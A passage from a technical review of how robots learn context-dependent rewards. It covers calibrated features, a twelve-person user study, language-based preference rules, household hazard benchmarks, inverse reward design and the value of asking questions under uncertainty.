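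The comparison changes several things at once, so it doesn't show which of them helps. The calibrated-features method uses named base features, a different kind of question and a simpler reward built on the features. In the first experiment, it also starts with two of the three reward features exactly right, because the researchers specify which feature depends on context and leave the others unchanged. Two more baselines would help separate these causes. One is a weighted sum of the uncalibrated features, which would show how much of the accuracy depends on context. The other has the same networks and weights as the calibrated-features method but learns everything from ordinary preference questions, which would isolate the effect of asking about one feature at a time.

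*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) provides some separate evidence that asking people about features helps. Its method asks people which of two examples they prefer and which features of an example they like. In tests with images and text, it learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons. However, those questions are about what the person prefers, while a contextual feature query is about how well the robot respects one concern.

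Ranking most pairs correctly also doesn't guarantee that a robot will move correctly. The robot heads for the state with the highest score, so one mistake at the top can matter more than many mistakes elsewhere. Suppose a learned reward orders 1,000 positions perfectly, except that it puts the worst position first. The robot goes to the worst position, even though the reward gets only 999 of the 499,500 possible pairs wrong, an accuracy of 99.8%.

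The random test pairs also mix contexts. Many compare a state beside a hot stove with one beside a cooler stove, and a reward can get some of these right just by scoring states with hotter stoves lower. That doesn't help a robot decide where to put its arm, because it can't change the heat. Accuracy on pairs with the same heat would be a better measure of how useful the reward is to the robot, and a test in which the arm plans and carries out whole movements would be better still.

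### Why the robot did not learn that a cold stove is harmless

The coverage problem in the simulations affected the paper's opening example, a stove that is off. When Forsey-Smerek and colleagues plotted the learned feature for stove distance at zero heat, it still gave different values to positions near and far from the stove. The feature for laptop distance had the same problem when the cup was empty.

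The software drew the heat at random from a continuous range, so the 200 states in 100 questions would include about two with a heat below 0.01 and almost certainly none at exactly 0. Even from the two coolest states, the network would learn that distance matters. Asking ten times as many random questions wouldn't help, because the chance of drawing exactly 0 would still be negligible.

The block scene shows that the method can learn when a feature doesn't matter, if the data include such cases. In this scene, the simulated person doesn't mind how high the arm carries a light block. Under the researchers' formula, a block is "light" if its weight is in the lowest 18% of the range, which would be true in around 37 of 200 random states. The learned feature gave similar values to all heights when the arm carried nothing, and separated them more sharply as the block got heavier.

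A related failure occurs when the feature varies only in a small region. With a full cup, the correct function for laptop distance stays at 0 until the arm is about 87% of the way to the maximum distance, then rises. If distances were evenly spread, about three of 200 random states would have a nearly full cup (above 0.9) and a distance in that outer region. When the cup was full, the learned feature gave low values to most positions, including those at the far edge that should have scored high.

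The accuracy figures in the first table barely reflect the cold-stove failure, because the software drew the test states the same way as the training states and almost none of the test pairs included a stove that was off. A robot could score 80% on this test and still take a needless detour around a cold stove.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest two remedies besides collecting many answers within a single important context. One is active learning, in which the software selects the questions likely to be most informative instead of drawing them at random. The other is data augmentation, which creates extra training examples from existing ones.

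Active learning would work only if its candidate questions included a stove at exactly zero heat. If the software drew its candidates from the same continuous range, it could never ask about that case. The simplest remedy is for the designer to set the heat to zero in some of the training states, but then the designer has to know that "off" is special. That weakens one advantage of the method, that nobody has to identify the relevant context in advance. Knowing this is easy for a stove, because the dial shows the off position, but it would be harder for a condition whose special values nobody had thought of.

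Under the simulated person's rule, concern jumps as soon as the stove comes on, which makes the problem worse than it might be in a real kitchen. If a person's concern grew gradually with the heat, a network could extrapolate from their answers about barely warm stoves to cold ones.

### Teaching by twelve people

The user study avoided this problem by using only eight heat levels, including off. It also used four utensils of different sharpness. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues recruited twelve people aged 22 to 65 (average 29) and paid each $25 for a session of 70 to 90 minutes. After 50 practice questions about a cup and a laptop, each participant answered 100 contextual feature queries about distance from a stove and 100 about a utensil's distance from a person. The instructions estimated 8 to 10 minutes for each set of 100, or five to six seconds per question. Participants saw the states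 on a screen and could look at them from different angles.

Before each set, participants wrote a sentence or two about how they wanted context to affect the distance. After the set, the software trained one calibrated feature on the first 25 answers, another on the first 50 and a third on all 100, which took about a minute on a laptop. The participants then inspected these three models and the uncalibrated base feature without knowing which was which. Each model appeared as a cloud of coloured points around the robot, and a slider changed the context.

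Participants rated each model on four statements, such as whether the model accurately captured their preferences, for a total score between 4 and 28. They also ranked the four models from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

| | Base feature | 25 answers | 50 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove distance, average rating | 13.7 | 18.3 | 22.6 | 22.6 |
| Stove distance, average rank | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
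| Human distance, average rating | 10.9 | 20.5 | 22.0 | 22.8 |
| Human distance, average rank | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

The number of answers significantly affected the ratings (F(3,33) = 19.49, p < 0.001) in a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares the differences between models with the remaining variation within participants. All three calibrated features scored significantly higher than the base feature, and 50 answers were significantly better than 25. Between 50 and 100 answers, the average rating across both features rose only from 22.3 to 22.7, which was not a significant difference. For stove distance, participants ranked the model with 50 answers slightly above the one with 100.

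If 50 answers are enough, teaching a feature takes about five minutes. A kitchen robot with ten context-dependent features would then need 40 to 50 minutes of a person's time before it could start asking about priorities.

The comparison with the base feature is weaker evidence of learning than it looks. The base feature doesn't change with context, so a participant who moved the slider and saw nothing happen could tell that this model had not learned from the teaching. Nearly any model that responded to heat in the right direction would look better, and one of the four statements was about whether the model was responsive to the participant's input. The improvement from 25 to 50 answers is stronger evidence, since all the models in that comparison responded to context.

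These ratings also can't be checked against a ground truth. Participants judged whether a cloud of points matched what they had in mind, just after spending several minutes teaching the model. A stricter test would hold back some of each person's answers and check whether the model predicted them. Another would show participants a model trained on somebody else's answers. All twelve answered the same 100 pairs, so the data suit both tests.

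The display also could not reveal some kinds of error, because the slider changed only the condition participants were teaching and the software held the other at zero. If a model had wrongly learned that a utensil's sharpness affects how far the arm should stay from the stove, participants would not have seen the mistake.

The participants' written descriptions show how much their preferences differed. For distance from a person, six wrote that sharper utensils should stay further away. Two others added that spoons and spatulas are equally sharp. The remaining four each had their own rule. One wanted knives very far away, forks at half an arm's length and spoons no closer than a hand's length. Another wanted a personal space that no utensil should enter, and a larger one for sharper objects.

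These counts may overstate the agreement. A single reviewer sorted the descriptions and grouped people together when they had written in general terms. Two people who both wrote that sharper utensils should be further away may have had quite different distances in mind. The researchers conclude that a robot could start from a common pattern but would still need to adapt to each person. That seems right, and the need to adapt limits the savings from reusing one person's calibrated features for somebody else.

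The study tested only the first half of the method, in which participants taught calibrated features. No robot then learned their priorities from a few preference questions or moved according to what they had taught. The evidence that 5 to 10 questions are enough to learn a new reward therefore comes entirely from simulated people. The study also didn't measure participants' priorities, so whether real people can keep those priorities out of their answers to contextual feature queries remains untested.

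### Work since the study

The news on Bobu's website, which runs to the summer of 2026, lists several later papers on reward learning but no replication of this one. Two of the later papers address related problems. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) deals with demonstrations that may underemphasise a feature or not cover every relevant situation. The robot works out which features it has learned too little about and asks targeted questions about them. These worked better than random questions, and the researchers also tested the method with users and on a real robot arm. The method is relevant to the cold stove failure, which came from random questions that missed the important case. But a robot that detects it has learned too little about stove distance in general may still not detect that the gap is at zero heat.

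In the simulations, the network for stove distance had to learn from 100 answers alone to ignore most of the 23 numbers in the state. The other paper, *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2026), instead uses a language model to work out from a person's instruction which parts of the state matter, and trains the reward to ignore the rest.

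## Can people tell a robot in words what matters in each context?

A person who chooses the longer path for a robot's arm around a stove may be worried about the heat, a pan handle or a child standing nearby. A paired comparison records only which path the person chose. If the person adds "because the stove is hot", the robot also learns the reason and can infer that the shortcut is fine when the stove is cold.

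Telling a robot in words what matters in each context can save many questions. The simulated scenes of Forsey-Smerek and colleagues allow 69 pairings of a condition with a concern, and a person can name one of them in a single sentence. Identifying it by asking the person to choose between two options would take at least seven comparisons, even if every question were perfectly chosen and every answer were correct, because each comparison has only two possible answers.

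But "Keep away from the stove when it's hot" doesn't specify a distance or a temperature. Hwang and colleagues describe a similar division, in which demonstrations show how to act and language specifies what is important. They also warn that real instructions are often ambiguous.

### A robot that stores its rules as sentences

Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, built a system that handles such instructions from start to finish. It steers a mobile robot through rooms shared with people. For example, someone in a kitchen might tell the robot, "Keep clear of me while I'm cooking."

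A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, first describes what the robot's camera sees. It lists the objects and their approximate distances, notes whether anyone is present, describes the lighting and the type of room, and adds a sentence or two about what is going on.

A language model then receives this description, the person's remark and all the rules stored so far. It turns the remark into a rule with conditions, such as the room, the lighting, whether people are present and the relevant objects. If the person didn't mention a condition, the model can fill it in from the scene. It can also modify an existing rule or delete one that the new remark contradicts. Two objectives, reaching the goal and avoiding collisions, always apply, and the model has instructions to reject any rule that conflicts with them. The rules stay in plain language, so the user can read and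 edit them.

Finally, a language model selects the rules that fit the current scene and turns them into four weights between 0 and 1, which set the importance of a short route, distance from obstacles, distance from people, and the robot's speed. For the cook, the weight on distance from people might be 0.9. The whole system therefore maps context to weights, like the table $W$ of Belogolovsky and colleagues, but a person can write the mapping by talking.

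### Why the robot can change its behaviour at once

A robot normally learns a policy for one fixed reward, so changing the reward's weights means training again. Sethuraman and colleagues instead use a policy that takes the weights as an input, along with the robot's sensor data. The reward is still a weighted sum of objectives, but training covers many different weightings. In the same corridor, the policy learns to swing wide around a person when the weight on human distance is 0.9 and to pass close by when it is 0.1. Changing the weight later switches the behaviour, because training covered both.

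This works only for objectives included in training. The policy has no weight for hot stoves, so a rule about a hot stove could only raise the weight on distance from obstacles in general. A weight also can't specify a minimum distance, so the participant who wanted the arm to stay at least half a countertop from the stove could only get a weight such as 0.8.

The language models are also slow. On the robot, describing the scene took 9.6 seconds on average, updating the rules took 5.9 and computing the weights took 3.3. The policy uses the old weights meanwhile, so a change in the scene takes about 13 seconds to affect the robot's behaviour. At its normal speed in the office test, the robot travels 3 metres in that time, which is longer than the 2.8-metre route. It still avoids collisions, but it may pass somebody who walks in before it starts giving them the extra space they asked for.

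### How well each part worked

The researchers tested six vision-language models on 70 photographs of indoor scenes. The one they chose, Gemini 2.0 Flash, identified the room correctly 98.6% of the time but found only 53.6% of the objects. The model that found the most objects found 54.2%. If Gemini found stoves at the same rate as other objects, a rule about stoves would fail to apply in almost half the cases where it should.

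To test the last step, they worked out the correct weights by hand for 27 scenes, using only the values 0, 0.5 and 1. The weights from Mistral Large 2.1, the most accurate model, were off by 0.10 on average. Those from Gemini 2.0 Flash were off by 0.44 on average, and by 0.81 for distance from people, which is close to getting the instruction backwards. The choice of language model therefore matters a great deal, although all the models tested are now old.

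In the user study, 24 people described how a robot should behave in four indoor scenes, then rated the rules that two language models made from their descriptions. On a seven-point scale, the rules scored 6.35 with Mistral Large 2.1 and 6.08 with GPT-4o, and the explanations scored 5.88 and 5.29. Participants evidently recognised their wishes in the rules. But no robot acted on the rules during the study, so participants never judged the behaviour the rules would produce.

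In a separate test of behaviour, the researchers ran a real robot in three places, five times per condition. The table compares its normal runs with runs in which it had to stay as far from people as possible.

| Place | Distance from people | Speed | Length of route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 1.01 → 1.25 m | 0.23 → 0.17 m/s | 2.82 → 2.66 m |
| Home kitchen | 1.42 → 2.01 m | 0.24 → 0.09 m/s | 3.26 → 3.88 m |
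| Supermarket | 0.94 → 1.23 m | 0.20 → 0.12 m/s | 2.31 → 3.28 m |

The robot kept further away in all three places, but it also slowed down, which was not part of the instruction. It slowed down again when the researchers asked for efficiency in the kitchen. The route became 9% shorter, but the robot's average speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second, so the trip would have taken more than twice as long. The policy's designers used "efficient" to mean a short path, but a person in a hurry would probably have meant a quick trip.

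### Saying it while pushing the robot

By contrast, a physical correction such as a push shows exactly where the arm should go but changes several features at once. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses speech to work out which of these changes the person intended.

The person pushes the robot and speaks at the same time. A language model picks out the features that the remark concerns. A second call to a language model suggests how much each weight should shift, $\mu_i$, and how confident the suggestion is. Each weight then changes by

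$$\Delta\theta_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i}{\Lambda_i\sigma_i^2 + 1}.$$

Here $\Delta\Phi_i$ is the change that the push made to feature $i$. The variance $\sigma_i^2$ is small when the remark is clear, so the suggested shift dominates, and large when the remark is vague, so the push dominates. $\Lambda_i$ limits changes to the weight and is large for features that the remark doesn't concern.

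Suppose someone pushes the arm away from a hot stove, which raises distance from the stove by 0.5 and lowers directness by 0.5. Let $\Lambda$ be 1 for features that the person's remark concerns and 100 for the others, and let $\sigma^2$ be 0.25 for a clear remark and 4 for a vague one. A clear remark then implies a shift of 1 in the weight on distance, and a vague one implies a shift of 0.2.

| What the person says | Change in weight on distance | Change in weight on directness |
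|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| "Careful!" | +0.44 | −0.40 |
| "Stay away from the stove!" | +0.90 | −0.005 |

Without the words, the robot concludes that the person dislikes direct routes. With the clear instruction, it changes almost only the weight on distance.

In a simulation with a robot arm, QuickLAP's error in the learned weights was 56% lower than with pushes alone. A language-only version, which used just the suggested shifts, did as well there and in a pilot study with twelve expert users. The physical correction mattered more when 15 non-experts taught a simulated car. QuickLAP's error was significantly lower than with pushes alone or the language-only version, and participants preferred it to both. Non-experts often said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any one feature. One person told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while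 steering towards it, and the combined update avoided the wrong change that the steering alone would have caused.

The participants were reproducing a driving style the researchers had shown them, so the study measured how well they could teach, not how well the car learned their own preferences. QuickLAP also does not limit its weights to particular conditions. If a person says "Stay away from the stove!" while the stove is hot, the higher weight on stove distance still applies when it is cold. This would do no harm if the distance feature were calibrated, because being near a cold stove would not reduce the reward.

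### Naming the concern behind a judgement

People can also use words to break an overall judgement into separate dimensions. Suppose a robot is serving toast. In one attempt it uses its fingers instead of the spatula, and in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. It is hard to say which attempt was better overall, but easy to say which was more hygienic. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lets people name the dimensions themselves and compare two attempts on each one. A single reward model takes the video and the name of the dimension as input, so it can treat "fast" and "speed" as nearly the same thing.

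For the toast task, people compared 295 pairs of videos and made 1,477 judgements under 41 names. Each judgement took about half as long as giving one overall preference, because people made several judgements each time they watched a pair. But with about five judgements per pair, each pair still took more than twice as long.

Torne and colleagues' method beat the next best one by an average of 38 percentage points on four tasks with a real robot arm. Part of this gain may come from its larger number of answers. In one simulated task, their method succeeded 84% of the time, while a method that learned from overall preferences succeeded 79% of the time when it had equally many comparisons, a difference within the margin of error. In another task, putting a nut on a peg, their method was clearly better (a throughput of 1.19 against 0.73).

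In the nut task, separate dimensions also let the robot learn to reach the right peg quickly, even though the demonstrations included fast attempts only for the left peg. The same policy could switch pegs without retraining, because it takes the desired score on each dimension as an input. Somebody still has to choose those scores whenever the situation changes. Stored rules like those of Sethuraman and colleagues could do this, for example by requiring a higher carefulness score when the robot is carrying glass.

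An older method, *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, asks people after each comparison which features drove their choice, and treats the features they leave out as irrelevant. It then makes new training pairs by swapping the values of one or more irrelevant features between the two options and keeping the same answer. If five unmentioned features differ between the options, one answer yields 31 extra pairs.

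Treating unmentioned features as irrelevant can go wrong when a feature is irrelevant only in the current context. Suppose a person beside a cold stove picks the shortcut over the detour "because it's quicker". Swapping the two paths' distances from the stove produces a second pair, in which a fast path far from the stove beats a slow path close to it. Together, the two pairs push the weight on distance from the stove towards zero. The researchers saw a version of this problem and assumed only that unmentioned features were irrelevant for the particular values in the pair. But their reward is a weighted sum with fixed weights, so the weight learned beside a cold stove would still apply beside a hot one.

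They also tested the method with 36 people, twelve for each type of question. Giving reasons led to more accurate rewards than giving comparisons alone. It didn't take significantly longer, though a study with twelve people per group could easily miss a moderate difference in time. As in the QuickLAP study, participants applied preferences that the researchers had given them.

### Letting a language model suggest what is missing

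Sometimes a person shows the robot what to do without saying why. In ALGAE, a method by Peng and colleagues, a language model supplies the missing explanation. The robot plans a movement with its current reward and compares it with the person's demonstration. The software gives both to GPT-4o, with a description of the task, and prompts it for one feature that explains the difference. GPT-4o names a feature, such as distance to the stove, and writes code to compute it. The robot then refits the reward's weights and repeats the process until its movement matches the demonstration.

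The comparisons in this study help separate general knowledge from teaching. After moving the goal to a new place, the researchers scored each method's movement from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best).

| Concern to discover | ALGAE | Language model writes the whole reward | Reward learned from the raw state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stove, in a grid world | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Laptop, with a robot arm | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
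| Person nearby, with a robot arm | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

General knowledge alone did much better than demonstrations alone. Adding the demonstrations helped a lot with the stove and the laptop, but not with the person. The tests favoured ALGAE, because the software used the true features to decide when the robot had learned enough. Peng and colleagues also say that the method works only where the language model's predictions match what the user wants.

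### How much do models already know about household hazards?

Nobody has to teach a model that hot burners are dangerous and cold ones are not if it already has that knowledge. Recent benchmarks test for this kind of knowledge. Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSafe*, gave models written descriptions of a home and asked whether an action was safe, such as wiping a burner, which is safe only when the burner is cold. The models also had to plan whole tasks in homes with about twelve potential hazards each, some of which arose only during or after the task, such as a stove left on.

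*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that recognise a kitchen hazard also deal with it while doing something else. In *WAtcher* (2026), a model sees the scene and the robot's next movement, and has to predict whether something dangerous will happen within about a second. In *HomeSafeBench* (2025), the model explores a simulated home and reports the hazards it finds.

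| Test | What the model receives | Best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge one action (Farag and colleagues) | written description | 92.6% |
| Finish a task with no hazard (Farag and colleagues) | written description | 78.2% |
| Recognise a kitchen hazard (Torres-Fonseca and colleagues) | images and description | 92.5% |
| Recognise a kitchen hazard (Torres-Fonseca and colleagues) | images only | 52.5% |
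| Deal with the hazard (Torres-Fonseca and colleagues) | images and description | 60.1% |
| Deal with the hazard (Torres-Fonseca and colleagues) | images only | 33.1% |
| Foresee danger in the next movement (*WAtcher*) | camera views, robot state and planned movement | 73.0% |
| Explore a home and report hazards (*HomeSafeBench*) | camera views | 34.7 out of 100 (human: 98.0) |

Models mostly know the facts, then, but often fail to use them in the middle of a task or to see that they apply. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised every fire hazard from images alone but dealt with only 29% of them. When it also had a written description of the scene, it dealt with them all. The 2.5 Pro scores come from only 100 examples, and the named models in these tests are older than the current ones, so today's models may well do better. But in the main test in *WAtcher* (November 2026), the ten general models still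 missed most of the collisions caused by commands to move two arms together. Richer inputs and an example of each hazard raised the best score to 81.0%, while a detector trained for the purpose averaged 94.2%.

Some of the errors occur because the models don't take context into account. When a knife was near a person's hand, the models in *WAtcher* reacted to the knife and not to where the hand was. Gemini 3 Pro caught 99.2% of the unsafe actions in CAPSafe, but it also called 22.7% of the safe ones unsafe. A robot with this bias would take unnecessary detours, for example around a stove that is cold.

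Farag and colleagues also show how much it helps to tell a model what to watch for. Without safety advice, Gemini 3 Pro completed 35.8% of the tasks safely. Written guidelines raised this to 67.5%, worked examples to 58.0%, and both together to 76.1%. For the weaker Qwen2.5-72B, guidelines added only 2.5 percentage points, while examples added 23. So general guidelines work well only if the model can apply them to the specific case, and weaker models need worked examples.

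### Where words and general knowledge run out

When two answers to the same comparison disagree, the fitted reward falls somewhere in between, but conflicting rules have to be interpreted. Suppose a person says "Go slowly in the kitchen" on Monday and "Hurry up, there's nobody here" on Tuesday. The second remark could be an exception for an empty kitchen or a change of mind. If the system of Sethuraman and colleagues treats it as a change of mind and deletes Monday's rule, the robot may later rush past someone at the stove. They suggest that the robot should ask the user in such cases rather than let the language model decide.

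Even consistent rules may overlap. One rule might require low speed in dim light and another high speed in an empty kitchen, without specifying the speed for a kitchen that is both dim and empty. Rustagi and colleagues' planner avoids this problem with a fixed ranking of contexts, which someone has to supply.

A robot can apply the wrong rule if its description of the scene is wrong, however well the person phrased the rule. Sethuraman and colleagues warn that if the vision-language model reports a person who isn't there, or misses one who is, the weights can change unexpectedly. They propose having several models check each other's descriptions. That would help less when the camera can't show the relevant condition. Many stoves look the same hot or cold. In *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated home for testing robots, the same smoke alarm may mean a pan on fire, somebody cooking or a faulty sensor.

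Better models could fix many of these errors, but they would still lack information about what a particular person wants. The hazard benchmarks mark answers against fixed rules, such as the 41 causes of harm in CAPSafe. A model with a perfect score would recognise that a hot burner is dangerous, but it could still miss that one participant in the calibrated-features study wanted the arm kept away from the space above a stove even when the stove was off. That person could say so, but *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, by Peng, Bobu and colleagues, points out that other preferences are harder to put into words. The robot still has to learn those from a person's comparisons or pushes.

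## What should a robot do in a context nobody has taught it?

Suppose people taught a robot to reach past a stove, but they only ever saw the stove cold, and now it is hot. As before, the robot's reward is $e + whd$, where $e$ is speed, $h$ is heat and $d$ is distance from the stove. Heat was zero throughout training, so the data don't constrain $w$. They fit "distance never matters" ($w=0$) and "distance matters when the stove is hot" ($w=3$) equally well. Beside the hot stove, the shortcut has a reward of 1 under either value of $w$, but the detour has a reward of 0 if $w=0$ and 3 if $w=3$.

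A robot that allows for both possibilities can choose a path that is tolerable whichever one is true, or it can ask somebody.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, worked out the cautious response for rewards that a designer writes by hand. A designer usually has certain situations in mind and checks that the reward leads to good behaviour in them. The method therefore treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of those situations. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if the resulting behaviour in the training environment is good by the designer's true standards:

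$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big).$$

Here $\tilde w$ are the weights that the designer wrote down and $w^*$ are the true ones. The vector $\tilde\phi$ holds the average feature totals of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in training, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the designer picks good rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior, the probability of each possible set of true weights given what the designer wrote:

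$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)}{Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*).$$

$P(w^*)$ is the probability of $w^*$ before seeing the written reward. $Z(w^*)$ sums the exponential over every reward the designer could have written, which prevents the posterior from favouring weights just because they give all behaviour a high score.

When a designer leaves distance from a hot stove out of the reward, the robot can learn from the omission only if the designer tested it beside a hot stove. In the kitchen, suppose the designer chose between a reward for speed alone ($\tilde w=0$) and one that also counts distance from a hot stove ($\tilde w=3$), and wrote the first. Let $\beta$ be 1, let the true weight $w$ be 0 or 3 with equal prior probability, and let the robot always take the path that its written reward ranks higher. If the designer tested the robot only beside a cold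 stove, both rewards sent the arm over the burner, so the posterior stays at 50% each. If the stove was hot during testing, the designer would have written the speed-only reward 73% of the time if $w$ were 0 and 12% of the time if it were 3, so the posterior probability that distance matters falls to 14%.

Computing $Z$ exactly is rarely possible, because it requires solving a planning problem for every candidate reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of rewards. The other runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if the robot had watched $\beta$ demonstrations with the features $\tilde\phi$.

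Their planner draws several sets of weights from the posterior and looks for the path whose lowest score under any of them is highest. If the robot maximised its expected reward instead, the posterior would have little effect, because that is the same as planning with the average weights.

### Driving around lava

In the experiment, a simulated robot had to cross a grid world called Lavaland to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also had lava on 5% of their squares, and the written reward did not account for it. The experiment measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

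In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for lava that was always zero in training, like $hd$ in the kitchen. Another version had two sensors that agreed in training but disagreed on lava, which one identified as grass and the other as the target. A robot that took its reward literally might drive to the lava as if it were the target. A robot using inverse reward design could not tell which sensor the designer had meant to rely on, so it went to a square that both identified as the target.

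The hardest versions had no feature for lava. The robot received 50 numbers for each square, and lava produced different numbers from the other terrains. When the written reward was a weighted sum of these raw numbers, the cautious robot still avoided lava, because rewards that would penalise lava fitted the training data as well as the written one. The robot did worse when software first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The software could label a lava square as the target, which removed most of the evidence that the square was unusual.

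Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their method substantially outperformed a robot that took the written reward literally. But the designers were simulated, and in the simpler versions of the experiment the software picked the written reward at random. The results show that the inference works when its assumptions roughly hold, but not whether real designers' omissions follow the same pattern.

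### Why the worst case needs a reference point

When the weight is uncertain, as when the heat was hidden, a robot that guards against the worst case chooses differently depending on whether its reward counts distance as a bonus or closeness as a penalty. Under the bonus form, $e + whd$, with $w$ equal to 0 or 3, the worst scores are 1 for the shortcut and 0 for the detour, so the robot takes the shortcut and moves its arm over the hot burner.

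Under the penalty form, $e - wh(1-d)$, the shortcut scores $1-w$ and the detour scores 0. Their worst scores are −2 and 0, so the robot takes the detour. But the detour's score minus the shortcut's is $w-1$ under both formulas, so both formulas rank the paths identically for every $w$. A robot that maximised expected reward would behave the same under both.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that rewards are relative and "need a reference point". Their planner computes a baseline score for each possible set of weights and subtracts it from each path's score under those weights before looking for the worst case. They tried three baselines: the score of the robot's starting state, the average score of its behaviour in training, and a quantity that reflects the scores of all the available paths. For each baseline, the table gives the worst score of the shortcut in the kitchen, followed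 by that of the detour.

| Baseline | Distance as a bonus | Closeness as a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 0: shortcut | −2 and 0: detour |
| Starting state, arm clear of the stove | −2 and 0: detour | −2 and 0: detour |
| Starting state, arm over the burner | 1 and 0: shortcut | 1 and 0: shortcut |
| Average behaviour in training | 0 and −1: shortcut | −3 and −1: detour |
| All available paths | −2.1 and −1.3: detour | −2.1 and −1.3: detour |

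With the starting state as the baseline, the two formulas always agree, and a robot that is very unsure tends to stay where it is. But the choice of path now depends on where the arm starts. If it starts over the burner, being close to the heat counts as normal, and the robot treats the detour as a risk taken for a benefit that may not exist.

Using average training behaviour as the baseline does not make the formulas agree. They differ by $wh$, which is zero beside a cold stove, so a baseline from a cold kitchen cannot remove the difference in a hot one. The average-behaviour baseline still did best in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect it did so because the test maps were so similar to the training maps that the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route. They expect the best choice of baseline to vary with the situation.

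The last baseline is the logarithm of the sum of $e^{\text{score}}$ over all paths. Subtracting it turns each score into the logarithm of a probability, which for two paths is the Bradley-Terry probability that a person would choose that path. People would choose the shortcut 73% of the time if $w$ is 0 and 12% if $w$ is 3. They would choose the detour 27% of the time if $w$ is 0 and 88% if $w$ is 3. The detour has the better worst case, 27% against 12%. This is a sensible reason to take it, because wrongly taking the shortcut loses 2 points of utility and wrongly taking the detour loses only 1.

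The planner can also compute the worst case either at each moment of a movement or once for the whole movement. Computing it at each moment is more cautious, because a different set of weights can be the worst each time. It was also much more reliable in Lavaland. The planner had only a limited sample of weights there, and a single set rarely captured the worst case for every type of terrain.

### What caution costs, and when to ask

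A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as the giant pot of gold in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In a kitchen, it would take long detours around a new toaster, a bowl of fruit and a stove whose display has changed colour.

Worst-case planning also ignores how likely the worst case is. If there is only a 1% chance that $w$ is 3, the detour's average utility is 0.03, against 1 for the shortcut, so a robot that takes the detour whenever $w=3$ is possible gives up 0.97 per trip on average. Whether it takes the detour also depends on luck, because a planner that draws 100 weights from the posterior has a 63% chance of drawing at least one 3.

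Asking can avoid both losses. Let $p$ be the probability that $w$ is 3. Without asking, the robot can expect 1 from the shortcut or $3p$ from the detour. If it asks first and gets a correct answer, it can expect $(1-p) + 3p = 1 + 2p$. The benefit of asking is the difference between this and the better of the first two figures:

| Chance that distance matters when hot | Best without asking | After asking | Benefit of asking |
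|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| 33% | 1.00 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.70 | 2.80 | 0.10 |

The robot should ask somebody a question when the benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of the interruption. Beside a cold stove, the benefit is zero because the shortcut is better whatever $w$ is. It is also zero beside a hot stove if the robot knows that $w$ is either 2 or 3, since the detour is better in both cases. Uncertainty about the reward therefore justifies a question only if the answer could change what the robot does.

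Rohin Shah and colleagues made this argument in 2020 using assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistance game as one in which a user and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function that the assistant is initially uncertain about. The assistant can therefore weigh asking a question against its other possible actions. A robot can wait to ask about hot stoves until it encounters one, whereas a system that collects all its answers before it starts work has to guess which ones it will need.

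The calculation relies on $p$, and a robot trained beside cold stoves has no data to estimate it from. The designer has to supply an estimate, or a language model could, since such models already encode the fact that hot burners are dangerous. If the estimate is far too low, the robot will take the shortcut without asking. Worst-case planning doesn't need $p$, which is the main argument for using it when a mistake would be severe and nobody is there to answer the robot's questions.

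A robot could also combine the two responses by waiting at a safe distance from the stove while it asks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that using the posterior to choose follow-up questions for the designer would be key, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) took up the idea.

### Working out what to ask about

If a robot asks "What should I do?", the person has to work out what information the robot needs. Merker and colleagues designed a robot that identifies which feature its demonstrations have left unclear and names it. They start from the problem that demonstrations can be ambiguous. If the robot's arm passes a laptop at many different distances, the person may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on keeping the coffee cup upright.

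The method uses how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. A person who cares about a feature tends to keep it at similar values, while a feature that nobody cares about varies widely. Features differ in how much variation counts as wide, so the researchers simulated demonstrators for each subset of features a person could care about. They recorded how much each feature varied when demonstrators cared about it and when they didn't.

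The robot compares its real demonstrations with these records. For every subset of features, it calculates

$$P(\text{subset neglected} \mid \text{spreads}) \propto P(\text{subset})\prod_i P(\sigma_i^2 \mid o_i),$$

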